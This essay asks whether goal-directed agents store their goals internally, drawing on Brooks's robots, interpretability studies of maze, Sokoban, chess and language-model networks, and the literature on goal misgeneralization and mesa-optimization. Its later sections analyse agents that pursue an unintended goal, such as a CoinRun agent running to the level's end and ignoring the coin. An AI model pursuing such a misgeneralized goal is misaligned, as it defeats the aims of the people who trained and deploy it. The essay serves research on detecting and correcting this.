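The result that comes nearest to requiring a stored goal is about memory of the environment, not of a goal. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that works in several environments without being told which one it is in. Suppose a robot reaches the same junction on wet days and dry days, and the correct turn depends on whether the floor is wet, which it can't sense there. If the robot does well on both kinds of day, its memory at the junction must differ between them. Otherwise it would take each turn as often on wet days as on dry days.

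They also calculate how different the memories must be, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose the robot's total reward falls short of the best possible by at most 0.05, it reaches the junction 90 per cent of the time, a wrong turn reduces the reward by 0.5, and delay reduces rewards at the junction to 90 per cent of their full value. Each environment then allows an overlap of 0.05/(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.12, so the difference must be at least about 0.75.

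In this theorem, too, the agent receives its goal again at every step. But the argument still works if we replace floors with goals. Suppose someone tells a robot once whether to go to the door or the window, then leaves. If the routes split at a junction that looks the same either way, a robot that usually gets to the right place must carry some trace of the instruction, unless it has left a mark on the floor. That trace need not be in one place or easy to read. A robot that only ever goes to the door needs no trace, because it can be wired to always turn the same way.

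This argument fits Allen well. Pathplan had to store an angle and a distance because the target changed from trip to trip and was chosen from camera or sonar data only at the start of each one. The goal of exploring never changed, so Brooks could build it into the wiring. On this argument, an agent needs a stored goal to switch between goals, but not to pursue a single one.

### Can a goal cause anything if no state stands for it?

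Fodor would have objected that a goal built into the wiring isn't a cause of behaviour. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he argued that a belief or desire can cause an action only when a representation with that content occurs in the mind, or is "tokened". Someone who has never wondered whether elephants wear pyjamas may in some sense already believe that they don't, but on Fodor's view that belief hasn't yet caused anything. He allowed that the rules for processing thoughts could be built into the machinery, but not the contents of the thoughts.

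On Fodor's view, the angle and distance in Pathplan are at least candidates for causes of the right kind, because they occur at a definite time and steer the robot. But the goal of exploring causes nothing, however useful it is to an observer, because "explore" never occurs in Allen.

Dennett's answer relies on tacit states, like the adding ability built into a calculator's circuits. A system that stores instructions also has to be able to follow them. If that ability consisted of further stored instructions, the system would need another ability to follow those, and so on forever. So some abilities must work without stored instructions. This argument is convincing, but Fodor had already accepted it for rules. It doesn't settle his disagreement with Dennett, which is about whether a goal can be built in the same way.

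An engineer who altered Whenlook or the corridor finder would change where the robot Allen went, so both are causes of its exploring by any ordinary standard. Fodor could agree and still deny that they cause it by meaning "explore". Dennett could reply that "Allen explores" still describes a real pattern in the robot's trips. I don't think these answers conflict as much as Fodor and Dennett supposed, since Fodor's is about how the individual causes work and Dennett's is about a pattern in the resulting behaviour.

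The difference matters when an agent has two possible reasons for one action. In a 1990 paper, the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon imagined Alice, who wants to send some email and to see her research assistant, and can do both at her office. Common sense allows that on a particular day only one of these reasons made her go. That can be true only if the reasons are separate states, each able to cause the trip without the other.

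They argued that some neural networks have no such states. They trained a small network to judge sixteen statements, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. The same connection weights stored all sixteen. When they trained another network on those statements plus one more, its weights differed throughout. They said it made no sense to ask which stored statement had produced a given answer, and that if human memory works like this, beliefs as people ordinarily understand them do not exist.

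Allen is more like Alice than like the network. When it sets off across a room, an engineer can check whether the heading came from Wander or Pathplan. Even when Avoid adds a heading to the push from nearby obstacles, the two exist separately beforehand. The problem that Ramsey, Stich and Garon described comes from storing many things in the same weights, so spreading control over many modules is not enough to produce it. But nobody can check in the same way whether Allen crossed the room to explore or to be far from where it started, because neither goal is a state that could have acted without the other.

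One reply to Ramsey and colleagues is that a network's activity during a single judgement is a separate state, even if its weights are not. They answered that such activity is too brief to be a belief, which can last for years. That answer is weaker for goals, since the goal of picking up a cup has to last only until the cup is in the hand. Experimenters can investigate whether trained networks contain activity of this kind.

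### Compiling the goal away

In the 1980s, Rosenschein and Kaelbling developed the compiled circuits that Brooks later cited. They called these machines situated automata. On their account, a machine's state carries the information that something is true if, given how the machine and its surroundings work, that thing is always true when the machine is in that state. For example, suppose a wire is on only when an obstacle is within half a metre. When the wire is on, it carries the information that an obstacle is that close, even though it contains no symbol for an obstacle or a distance.

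Kaelbling's program Gapps (1988) did something similar for goals. A designer wrote down conditions for the robot to achieve or maintain, ranked them, and added rules for reducing each goal to simpler ones. Gapps then translated everything into a fixed set of conditions and actions, which became a circuit. Suppose that a designer's first priority is to avoid obstacles and the second is to reach an exit door, and that a green sign hangs above every exit. The finished circuit might work like this:

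1. If an obstacle is close ahead, turn away from it.
2. Otherwise, if the green sign is to the left, turn left.
3. Otherwise, if the green sign is to the right, turn right.
4. Otherwise, drive forwards.

The designer's file contains an explicit goal, but the circuit doesn't. The designer would have to edit the file and recompile it to send the robot to the kitchen instead. To let a user choose the destination while the robot was running, the designer would need to add an input, and also some memory if the user gave the instruction only once.

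This example fits Garrabrant's conjecture, and anyone can read the goal and the assumptions about the world in the circuit's history. It also shows that a goal can be precise without being stored in the machine. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) recommends separating the form of a goal representation from its meaning, and Gapps separates them physically. The form stays in the file, while the meaning still determines whether the robot has succeeded. Kirsh would probably have said that the designer had done the thinking and hidden it, which is true, but the robot would still reach the door without a goal stored inside it.

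The meaning does depend on the designer, however. Müller distinguishes between a state that represents something for a person and one whose function within a larger system is to represent it, and doubts that anyone has shown how a machine could have a function independently of the people who use it. For example, a second designer who only wanted a robot that went to green signs could have written a different goal and ended up with exactly the same four rules as the exit robot's. The two circuits would behave identically in every building. If somebody had hung a green sign over a cupboard, both robots would go to it, and only the designers' files would show that this was a mistake for the exit robot.

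## Can a goal be found by examining a system's internals?

An engineer who traced every wire of the exit robot would find rules about obstacles and green signs, but nothing about exits. The engineer could be sure because the circuit is small and somebody designed it. A trained neural network may have millions or billions of weights that nobody chose. If a search of its internals finds no goal, there may be none to find, or the search may have been of the wrong kind.

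*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls a system goal-directed in its mechanism if someone can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. The paper conjectures that systems that behave as if they had goals will also be built this way, at least if the goals are complicated enough and the surroundings varied enough. The robot Allen explores without being built this way, but exploring may be too simple a goal to count against the conjecture.

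### One switch, two switches or none

Suppose someone tells a robot to go to the door or the window, and an engineer then opens up the robot. In the simplest robot, a single switch holds the goal. It is up for the door and down for the window.

In a second robot, the destination depends on two switches. The robot goes to the door if they are in the same position and to the window if they are in different positions. All four combinations are equally common. The engineer can't learn anything about the destination from one switch alone, because each switch is up half the time whether the robot is going to the door or the window. The goal is spread over both switches, and the engineer can always read it by examining them together.

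A third robot turns left at every junction, which in its building always leads to the door. The wiring and the floor plan cause its tendency to reach the door, but no switch or combination of switches encodes that tendency or specifies the door.

An engineer who tested the second robot's switches one at a time could easily mistake it for the third. The engineer could also mistake the third robot for the second by using a method powerful enough to work out the third robot's destination from its camera images.

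### Reading, removing and overwriting

To probe a system, an experimenter records its internal states many times, labels each recording with the information of interest, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label. The classifier then has to predict labels for recordings it hasn't seen. A linear probe gives each possible label k a score,

s(k) = w(k) · g,

where g is the list of recorded activations and w(k) is a list of weights learned for that label. The label with the highest score wins.

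A linear probe fails on the robot with two switches because no choice of weights lets it classify more than three of the four combinations correctly. A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can get all four right. But a flexible probe may calculate something the system never calculated, so experimenters often train a second probe on the system's raw input and check how much worse it does than the first.

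Ablation, or removing a part, tests whether the system needs that part. The result is hard to interpret alone, because removing a robot's battery would also stop it from reaching the door. If two parts do the same job, removing one may have no effect.

An experimenter can also change a state while the system runs. Activation patching replaces the state with its value from another run, such as one in which the robot was going to the window. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers to the activations. If the robot then turns towards the window, the state was helping to direct it.

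| What is inside | Probing | Removing | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component holds the goal | Works on that component alone | Losing that component ends pursuit of the goal | One change redirects the system |
| The goal is spread out | Works on several components together | The damage depends on how much the parts overlap | Several states may have to change together |
| No state encodes the tendency | Finds no state that specifies it | Losing part of the mechanism can end it | There is no value to replace |

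### Readable but overruled

A probe can show that information is present in a system, but only an intervention can show that the system uses it. Suppose the single switch in the first robot also controls a lamp on the robot's back. A probe could read the destination perfectly from the lamp, but covering the lamp or lighting it by hand would not change where the robot goes.

Even information that a system uses may not determine what it does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network that picks moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Earlier work had found that this network looks ahead, in that its activations represent later moves in a winning line. Sandmann and colleagues applied the network's final output stage to each of its 15 layers to see which move it would have chosen at that layer. In thousands of puzzles with one clearly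 winning move, a middle layer favoured that move but the network's final output was a different one.

Sandmann and colleagues examined 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". Probes could still decode the later moves of the winning line. Patching the squares in those moves lowered the odds of the winning move, so the look-ahead was having some effect. But 87.3 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. Late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers steered the network against that preference, it found the winning move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

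Some of this recovery may have come from a general push towards aggressive moves, which would help in puzzles where the answer is usually aggressive. Even so, an experimenter who had only probed and patched the look-ahead would have expected the network to solve puzzles that it got wrong.

### A network that tracks cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known search for a goal inside a trained network. Other researchers had trained the network, which has 3.5 million parameters, to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Across about 5,000 mazes, three measures of distance predicted its destination with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4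 per cent for always guessing the cheese.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels. Each is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels and found eleven with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced the values in those eleven channels with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most likely move at a fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent, so the channels also carry a little information about something else.

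Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage was often enough to send the network to a chosen spot while it ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for spots far from the route to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues measured control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step towards the chosen spot. It was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

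Each of the eleven channels shows the cheese's location by itself, so they are closer to several copies of one note than to the two switches, which share a destination between them.

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. That seems too strong, because a network that avoided cheese would also need to track it. Editing a channel changes where the network registers cheese, and later layers turn that information into an approach. Their results fit this reading. Subtracting the difference that cheese made to the activations often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, but adding an extra copy of it did not make the network seek cheese any more strongly.

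The researchers found no comparable channels for the corner. They could make the network more likely to go there by adding a list of numbers to its activations, but subtracting the same list did not make it less likely. The network's tendency to go to the corner may be more like the third robot's left turns, although failing to find a state in a network of this size is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

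### Plans without a stored preference

More recent work has found plans as well as locations. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules.

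Bush and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict, for every square of the board, which way the network would next push a box off it, if at all. The probe used 32 activations and five possible labels, so it had only 160 weights and little capacity to solve puzzles itself. It did far better than a probe given the raw board. When the researchers made the network wait before its first move, the plans that the probe read became more accurate.

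The researchers then built 200 levels in which the network could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. To make the network take the long route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to its activations along the short route, and the weights for the correct direction to its activations at the start of the long route.

| Route changed | Success with the probe's weights | Success with random weights |
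|---|---|---|
| The network's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's route | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. This is much stronger evidence than probing alone, because it shows that the network acts on the plans.

An earlier study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), also found that such a network acts on a plan in its internal states. The plan changed 60 per cent faster while the network was moving in circles than at other times, as if the network were using the delay to plan.

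In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of a similar network without using probes and found that many directly represent future movement in one direction. They then erased what 59 of these path channels had carried over from the previous step, which caused a 57.6 per cent drop in the rate of solved levels. Doing the same to the 37 other channels caused a drop of 10.5 per cent. Erasing more channels might do more damage whatever they contain, so they also did the same to a random 37 of the path channels, which still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent.

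Overwriting the channels for the network's own movement produced the intended move 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for an intervention based on a probe. For box movements the gap was small, at 86.3 against 82.5 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to the probes also giving weight to channels that only correlated with the plan.

The same network learned to favour short routes because it lost 0.1 points for every step in training, but no activation seems to encode this preference. Taufeeque and colleagues found nothing in the network that measures a route's length. The network builds routes outwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time, so a short route usually joins up first and then suppresses the alternatives. The researchers used this timing to make the network take the longer of two routes, which supports their explanation.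 They couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, so those might still include a measure of length.

This network therefore contains local information about where the targets are, a plan spread over dozens of channels, and a preference for short routes that exists only in how the plan grows. A probe for that preference would have no obvious representation to detect, even though the preference is easy to see in the network's behaviour.

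### A language model looking for the letter G

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open language model from 2025. The model moved one step at a time through text grids. The prompt marked the model's position with A, the walls with #, and the goal with G, and asked for the shortest route. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to dense mazes.

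The model chose worse moves as the grids became larger and more crowded. Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal, which left their difficulty unchanged. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the quality of the model's moves.

Adding a key to the grid changed the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, it took the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. They tested this attraction only through behaviour, and used their probes on grids without keys.

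The probes took the model's activations from before and after it reasoned about its next move, along with the coordinates of a square, and classified the square as a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1 per cent of the time and a small neural network 75.7 per cent, so the activations contained the information, but not in a simple form. The neural network tended to label several squares around the goal as the goal. Its top prediction was, on average, less than two squares from the actual goal.

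Reasoning lowered the probes' accuracy on the map from about 75 to 60 per cent, but raised their accuracy on the next move from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. A probe applied before reasoning predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing (0.25⁵).

Arghal and colleagues also asked whether the model's mistakes would be correct moves on its own internal map of the grid. They used a probe to reconstruct that map and worked out the best moves on it. Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many errors came from an imprecise map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

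The idea is reasonable, but the number is weaker evidence than it seems. In an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal, so some moves will look right by chance even if the map is slightly wrong. In the densest mazes, where chance helps less, the figure was only 37.4 per cent. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, at about 87 per cent compared with 82.5 per cent. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but more candidates also give any move more chances to count as right.

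Their interventions show that being able to read information in a model's activations can be very different from being able to control its behavior. They took pairs of grids that called for different moves and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's chosen move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers at once did. As a check, they also used pairs of grids that called for the same move. Copying left the move unchanged in all 144 of these cases, so the procedure wasn't simply breaking the model.

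Arghal and colleagues infer that the information is spread across layers. They may be right, but copying every layer at the part of the prompt that describes the grid is close to showing the model the other grid, so its success is weak evidence about where the information is. The single-layer results would also be expected if some of the readable information had no effect on the model's behavior.

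The probes decoded the location of the goal square, the surrounding map and the upcoming moves, but none decoded the aim of reaching G. That aim was in the prompt, where anyone could read and replace it.

### A thousand networks and two tasks

Rajcic and Søgaard tried to read goals from weights instead of activations. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two clusters of points, but the clusters' positions and spreads differed between tasks. They then applied linear and non-linear probes to the networks' raw weights to try to identify which task each network had learned. Both kinds of probe did no better than chance when there were enough examples to judge. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

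A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The first task needs the product of the weights to be 2, and the second needs it to be −2. The weights (1, 2) and (−1, −2) solve the first task, while (1, −2) and (−1, 2) solve the second. For either task, each weight is positive in one solution and negative in the other, just as each of the robot's two switches was up half the time. No linear probe can sort all four pairs by task, but multiplying the two weights identifies the task.

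Larger networks make the problem worse. Ten units in a middle layer can appear in 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network does, so the same position in the list of weights can have a different role in each network. A non-linear probe could in principle learn to account for this reordering, but a thousand examples may be far too few. In a linear network, multiplying the layers' weight matrices together removes the effect of the ordering, and a probe given the result would probably do much better.

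This explanation applies only if the networks had a middle layer, but Rajcic and Søgaard describe them only as linear feed-forward networks. Without a middle layer, the weights would directly describe the line that separates the two clusters. Failure would then be surprising, unless the two tasks needed nearly the same line.

In either case, the experiment has little bearing on most searches for goals. Bush and colleagues' probes read activations within one network, where each unit keeps its place and role across recordings. An experimenter could also tell the 1,000 networks apart without examining their internals, by comparing their outputs on the same points. But the result does suggest that a probe made for one network may be useless on another that does the same job. When Taufeeque and colleagues looked at four more Sokoban networks, they found the same kinds of channels but had to label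 them again.

### Cells that track how far a mouse has got

Rajcic and Søgaard also appeal to a study of mice, *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* (El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues, 2024), which they take to show that an animal can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. The researchers taught 13 mice to collect water from four of the nine locations in a maze in a fixed order and then start again. The four locations changed from task to task. After enough tasks, the mice often went straight from the fourth location back to the first on the first trial of a new task, so they had learned that the locations always formed a loop.

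El-Gaby and colleagues recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex of seven mice and found that 74 per cent of the neurons tracked progress towards the next reward. One cell might fire as the mouse set off, another when it was halfway there, and a third just before it arrived. This pattern held wherever the reward was and however long the route was.

These cells make it hard to find a state that identifies the goal, because a cell that fires halfway to every reward doesn't distinguish one reward from another. Such a cell resembles Integrate in Allen, which recorded how far the robot had travelled but not where it was going.

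But some of the same cells also carried information about particular places. One fired about three quarters of the way round the loop after the mouse received water at location 6. The mouse was in a different place at that point in each task, so comparing the cell's activity with the mouse's current position would have revealed no consistent pattern. The pattern appears only when someone measures progress from the last reward at location 6.

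El-Gaby and colleagues propose that groups of such cells act as memory buffers, one for each step, such as "water at location 6". Activity moves along a buffer as the mouse goes round the loop. When the activity gets back to the start of the buffer, it prompts the mouse to repeat the step. Together, the buffers would contain the whole route ahead. In line with this, a cell's activity at its usual point in the loop helped to predict whether the mouse would later return to the matching place, even after the researchers allowed for the mouse's choices on the previous ten trials.

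The study therefore gives Rajcic and Søgaard less support than they suggest. The mice seem to represent where they are going next, but this representation is spread across many cells and encodes the place by how long ago they were last there. These results come from recordings, so they can't show whether changing the cells' activity would send a mouse somewhere else.

### Opening up Allen

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* describes all of Allen's modules and wires, so we can compare what each method would report with what the robot actually contains. Suppose an experimenter records every variable during many trips and trains probes to predict where each trip will end. A probe of Pathplan's target would predict well and a probe of Wander's latest heading would be useless, so probing gives the right answer thus far.

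A flexible probe that also received Sonar's map of obstacles could probably predict Allen's path round a chair. The experimenter might then conclude that Allen plans its detours, although no module contains a planned detour and the probe computed the path. Runaway would cause a different mistake, because it keeps producing commands to retreat while Avoid is suppressing them. A probe could then detect a direction of escape that Allen had no tendency to follow at that moment.

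An experimenter could not train a probe to detect the goal of exploring from these recordings, because training requires examples in which the goal differs, and Allen always explores. If the experimenter switched the exploring layer off for half of the runs, a probe would easily tell the two halves apart, but only by detecting whether the layer was on.

Disconnecting Pathplan would end the trips to chosen places but leave Allen able to wander and avoid obstacles. Disconnecting Look or Whenlook would have much the same effect, though neither stores a destination. Disconnecting Forward would also end the trips, but only because Allen could no longer drive. Removing Collide might seem to change nothing, because the forces from Feelforce usually turn the robot away in time. An experimenter could then wrongly conclude that Collide plays no part in avoiding obstacles.

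Overwriting is the most informative method here, because it would distinguish Pathplan's target, which steers the trip, from Runaway's suppressed commands, which don't. But the experimenter would find no variable to change from "explore" to "patrol this corridor". The experimenter could come closest by setting Pathplan's target to the other end of the corridor after every search. Allen would then patrol, but the goal of patrolling would be stored outside Allen, in the experimenter's notes.

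## What goes wrong in goal misgeneralization if no part holds a goal?

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the maze network in which Mini and colleagues later looked for a goal. Their best-known experiment used another game, CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced to test how well agents handle unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

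Langosco and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 of these levels, then moved the coin to a random place. The network still dodged the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Counting coins is a poor way to detect this failure, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the difference could have come from better dodging. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent's average reward hardly changed.

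A little variety in training can prevent the failure. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels. When Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, it learned to get coins wherever they were. The mazes required more variety, as the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

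Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few unusual training levels may not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. In their main example, a mouse should go to the cheese, but the cheese is usually in the corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in one training level out of 200, and each level is worth at most 1 point. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1/200 = 0.005 points per level on average. If training stops when the average is within 0.01 points of the best possible, this mouse meets that standard. If the cheese is then away from the corner in 95 per cent of new levels, and the mouse loses 0.8 points each time it ignores the cheese, it loses an average of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 points per level.

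This argument shows that such a mouse can get through training, not that training will produce one. In the experiments, which used three simple games, standard training often produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. In two of the games, this happened until about 10 per cent of the training levels distinguished that goal from the right one. In the third, 1 per cent was enough to prevent it. Methods that searched for levels where the agent did badly usually needed fewer of these distinguishing levels.

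### Which definitions require a goal inside?

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour. The agent earns little reward in new conditions, but by Orseau and colleagues' calculation it is still better described as an agent with some goal than as a device. Langosco and colleagues tried this calculation on paths they had constructed in a small grid. A path to the place where the goal used to be scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device (lower is better), so it counted as goal-directed. A path that mostly wandered at random scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, so it did not count as goal-directed. They used the calculation only in this grid, and say that it quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. The claim that the CoinRun agent has a goal therefore rests on a less formal judgment.

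Shah and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, which must fit some goal other than the intended one, but they add that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new conditions. Their provisional test of capability is whether someone could tune the system to do the task quickly compared with training it from scratch. They state that the system need not represent a goal internally or desire to pursue one.

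Other definitions are less clear about this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that "learns a goal" that later turns out to be wrong, which sounds like something stored inside the AI. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) starts from behaviour, then introduces internally represented goals as a separate idea. The definition of mesa-optimization most clearly requires an internal goal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 to describe a trained model that runs its own search with an explicitly represented objective. Shah and colleagues treat this as one type of goal misgeneralization.

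An agent with an explicit goal can misgeneralize. In Shah and colleagues' simplest example, an assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It scores each flight with three weights, for cost, number of stops and flying at night. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant learns 1, −5 and 2. Both sets fit her past choices, because she always picked the flight without stops. Given two non-stop flights, one by day that costs 4 units and one by night that costs 8, Alice would take the day flight, because her weights score them −4 and −11. The assistant's weights score them 4 and 10, so it books the night flight. An engineer could find and correct this mistake in the three weights.

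CoinRun has no such list of numbers, but *Institutional AI* (2026) calls studies of this kind the most direct evidence that goals emerge spontaneously. One of Langosco and colleagues' experiments shows why that claim is too strong if a goal means an internal state. Their network had an actor, which picked the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic seems a natural place to look for a goal. Over 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference.

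The researchers then let the character pass through the wall at the end. The critic, which rated situations, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, but the actor, which chose the moves, kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times. The critic therefore rated one outcome highest while the actor brought about another. The actor may not represent any outcome, since a tendency to move right past obstacles would be enough to produce this behaviour, much as one of the robots at the junctions reached the door by always turning left.

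Under the behavioural definitions, an agent's goal can misgeneralize without anything inside the agent changing or breaking. The change is in the environment, where running to the right no longer leads to the coin.

### Three descriptions of Herbert

The open wall distinguished "move right" from "move to the wall", which no ordinary level could do. The same method would work on Herbert, the robot that collected soda cans. The following is reasoning about Herbert's design, not a reported experiment.

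According to Connell (1988), in *A Behavior-Based Arm Controller*, the reflex that closed Herbert's hand when something broke the finger beam was a behaviour called GRAB. The fingers opened to about 5 inches, and the arm could lift 1.5 pounds, almost twice the weight of a full can. Another behaviour, STOP, held the hand still for a moment when the beam changed, so that the fingers had time to close. A third, HOME, pulled the arm back whenever the hand had stopped away from its parking place. At least three descriptions fit what this robot did on an ordinary desk:

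- It collects empty cans.
- It collects light cylinders about the size of a can.
- It reaches out and returns, with whatever is in its hand.

The table gives the behaviour that each description predicts in less ordinary scenes, and what the design implies.

| Scene | Empty cans | Light cylinders | Reach and return | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full can stands on the desk | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |
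| A wooden dummy has the size, shape and weight of an empty can | Leaves it | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |
| An empty can lies crushed flat | Takes it | Leaves it | No prediction | Probably leaves it |
| Someone puts a stapler between the fingers | Lets go | Lets go | Brings it back | Brings it back |
| Someone removes the can after the arm starts to reach | Stops reaching | Stops reaching | Returns empty | Returns empty |

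The description "empty cans" gives wrong predictions in every scene, although it is the goal Brooks intended. "Light cylinders" predicts correctly whenever the object is selected using the laser scanner, because the scanner detected the shape of a can. It fails when a person intervenes after the robot has parked, because the arm's behaviours relied on sensors in the arm and hand rather than the laser. "Reach and return" makes no wrong predictions, but it can't predict which desk Herbert will stop at. The best description depends on whether the scene tests the whole robot or only the arm.

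Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail applies to Herbert as well as to the mouse. The description "empty can" adds two conditions to "light cylinder", that the object is a can and that it is empty, and the full can tests the second. If people in the office always finished their drinks before Herbert came round, nobody would notice that it was clearing away cylinders rather than empty cans.

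### The full can and the wooden dummy

Nobody trained Herbert, but testing in an office can stand in for training in these definitions. On Shah and colleagues' definition, it matters whether Herbert is capable of leaving full cans alone. The motors in its arm gave a crude measure of force, so an engineer could probably add a behaviour that let go of anything heavier than an empty can. That would be quick compared with building a new robot, so taking a full can is arguably goal misgeneralization.

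The wooden dummy is different, because nothing in the hand could distinguish wood from aluminium. Herbert would need a new sensor as well as a new behaviour, so taking the dummy looks like a failure of capability. Yet the robot does the same thing in both cases. Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't require the agent to be capable of the intended task, so it would probably treat the two cases alike. It is odd for whether the robot's goal was wrong to depend on sensors it doesn't use. But the difference matters to an engineer, who needs to know whether the existing hardware is good enough.

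### A simplified world

Brooks's warning in "Intelligence without Representation" about testing robots in simplified worlds applies here. He argued that one of a robot's modules can easily come to depend on the simplifications. Researchers then build other modules around it, so the dependence spreads, and they may have to rebuild the whole robot to move it to the real world.

Herbert's arm shows how such a dependence can spread. Its behaviours coordinated through the world, so a behaviour that needed the arm to retract could stop it, and HOME would then retract it. This made new behaviours easy to add, but it also meant that HOME retracted the arm after any stop, whether the hand had caught a can, reached the edge of its range or got stuck against a lamp.

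Brooks's answer was to test robots in the real world from the beginning. This removes the simplifications that researchers make on purpose, but a real office has its own regularities. For example, most things that look like soda cans there are soda cans. A robot that engineers have debugged there for a year may depend on that fact as much as the CoinRun agent depended on the position of the coin.

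### Three places for the fault

A single component can have the wrong trigger. Herbert's GRAB will close on a stapler even if every other part of the robot works as its designer intended. If the robot then delivers staplers as competently as cans, this is a failure of goal. If the hand instead closes on the edge of the desk and the robot can't move, this is a failure of capability, because the robot isn't achieving any other outcome.

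Arbitration can also fail when each component works well. Connell describes such a fault in the original subsumption architecture, where a module sent a single command and blocked a less important module for a fixed time. Suppose the block lasts ten seconds and the action takes three. If the blocked module sends its only command in the fourth second, the command is lost and the robot stands idle. Connell fixed this by making modules repeat their commands continuously and lose control as soon as they stopped sending them.

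That fault was a failure of capability because it left the robot unable to do something, but different wiring could produce a failure of goal. Herbert put a can down by lowering it until a wrist sensor detected a surface, which made a behaviour called DEPOSIT open the hand. If an engineer gave GRAB priority over DEPOSIT, the hand would stay closed while it held a can. Herbert would find cans, pick them up and carry them around, and an observer would say it was hoarding them.

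The agents' success may also have depended partly on their surroundings. A behaviour called SURFACE moved Herbert's hand along a table in small hops, using switches in the fingertips that responded to each contact. On a thick, soft cloth the switches might never respond, and the arm would probably fail to find the can. Similarly, the original CoinRun levels put the coin where the agent would reach it by running right. Only the surroundings change in both cases, but the cloth would cause a failure of capability, while moving the coin causes a failure of goal.

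The type of failure depends on whether the behaviour still reliably brings about some other outcome, not on where the fault is. Shah and colleagues illustrate the contrast with an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully and kept losing points.

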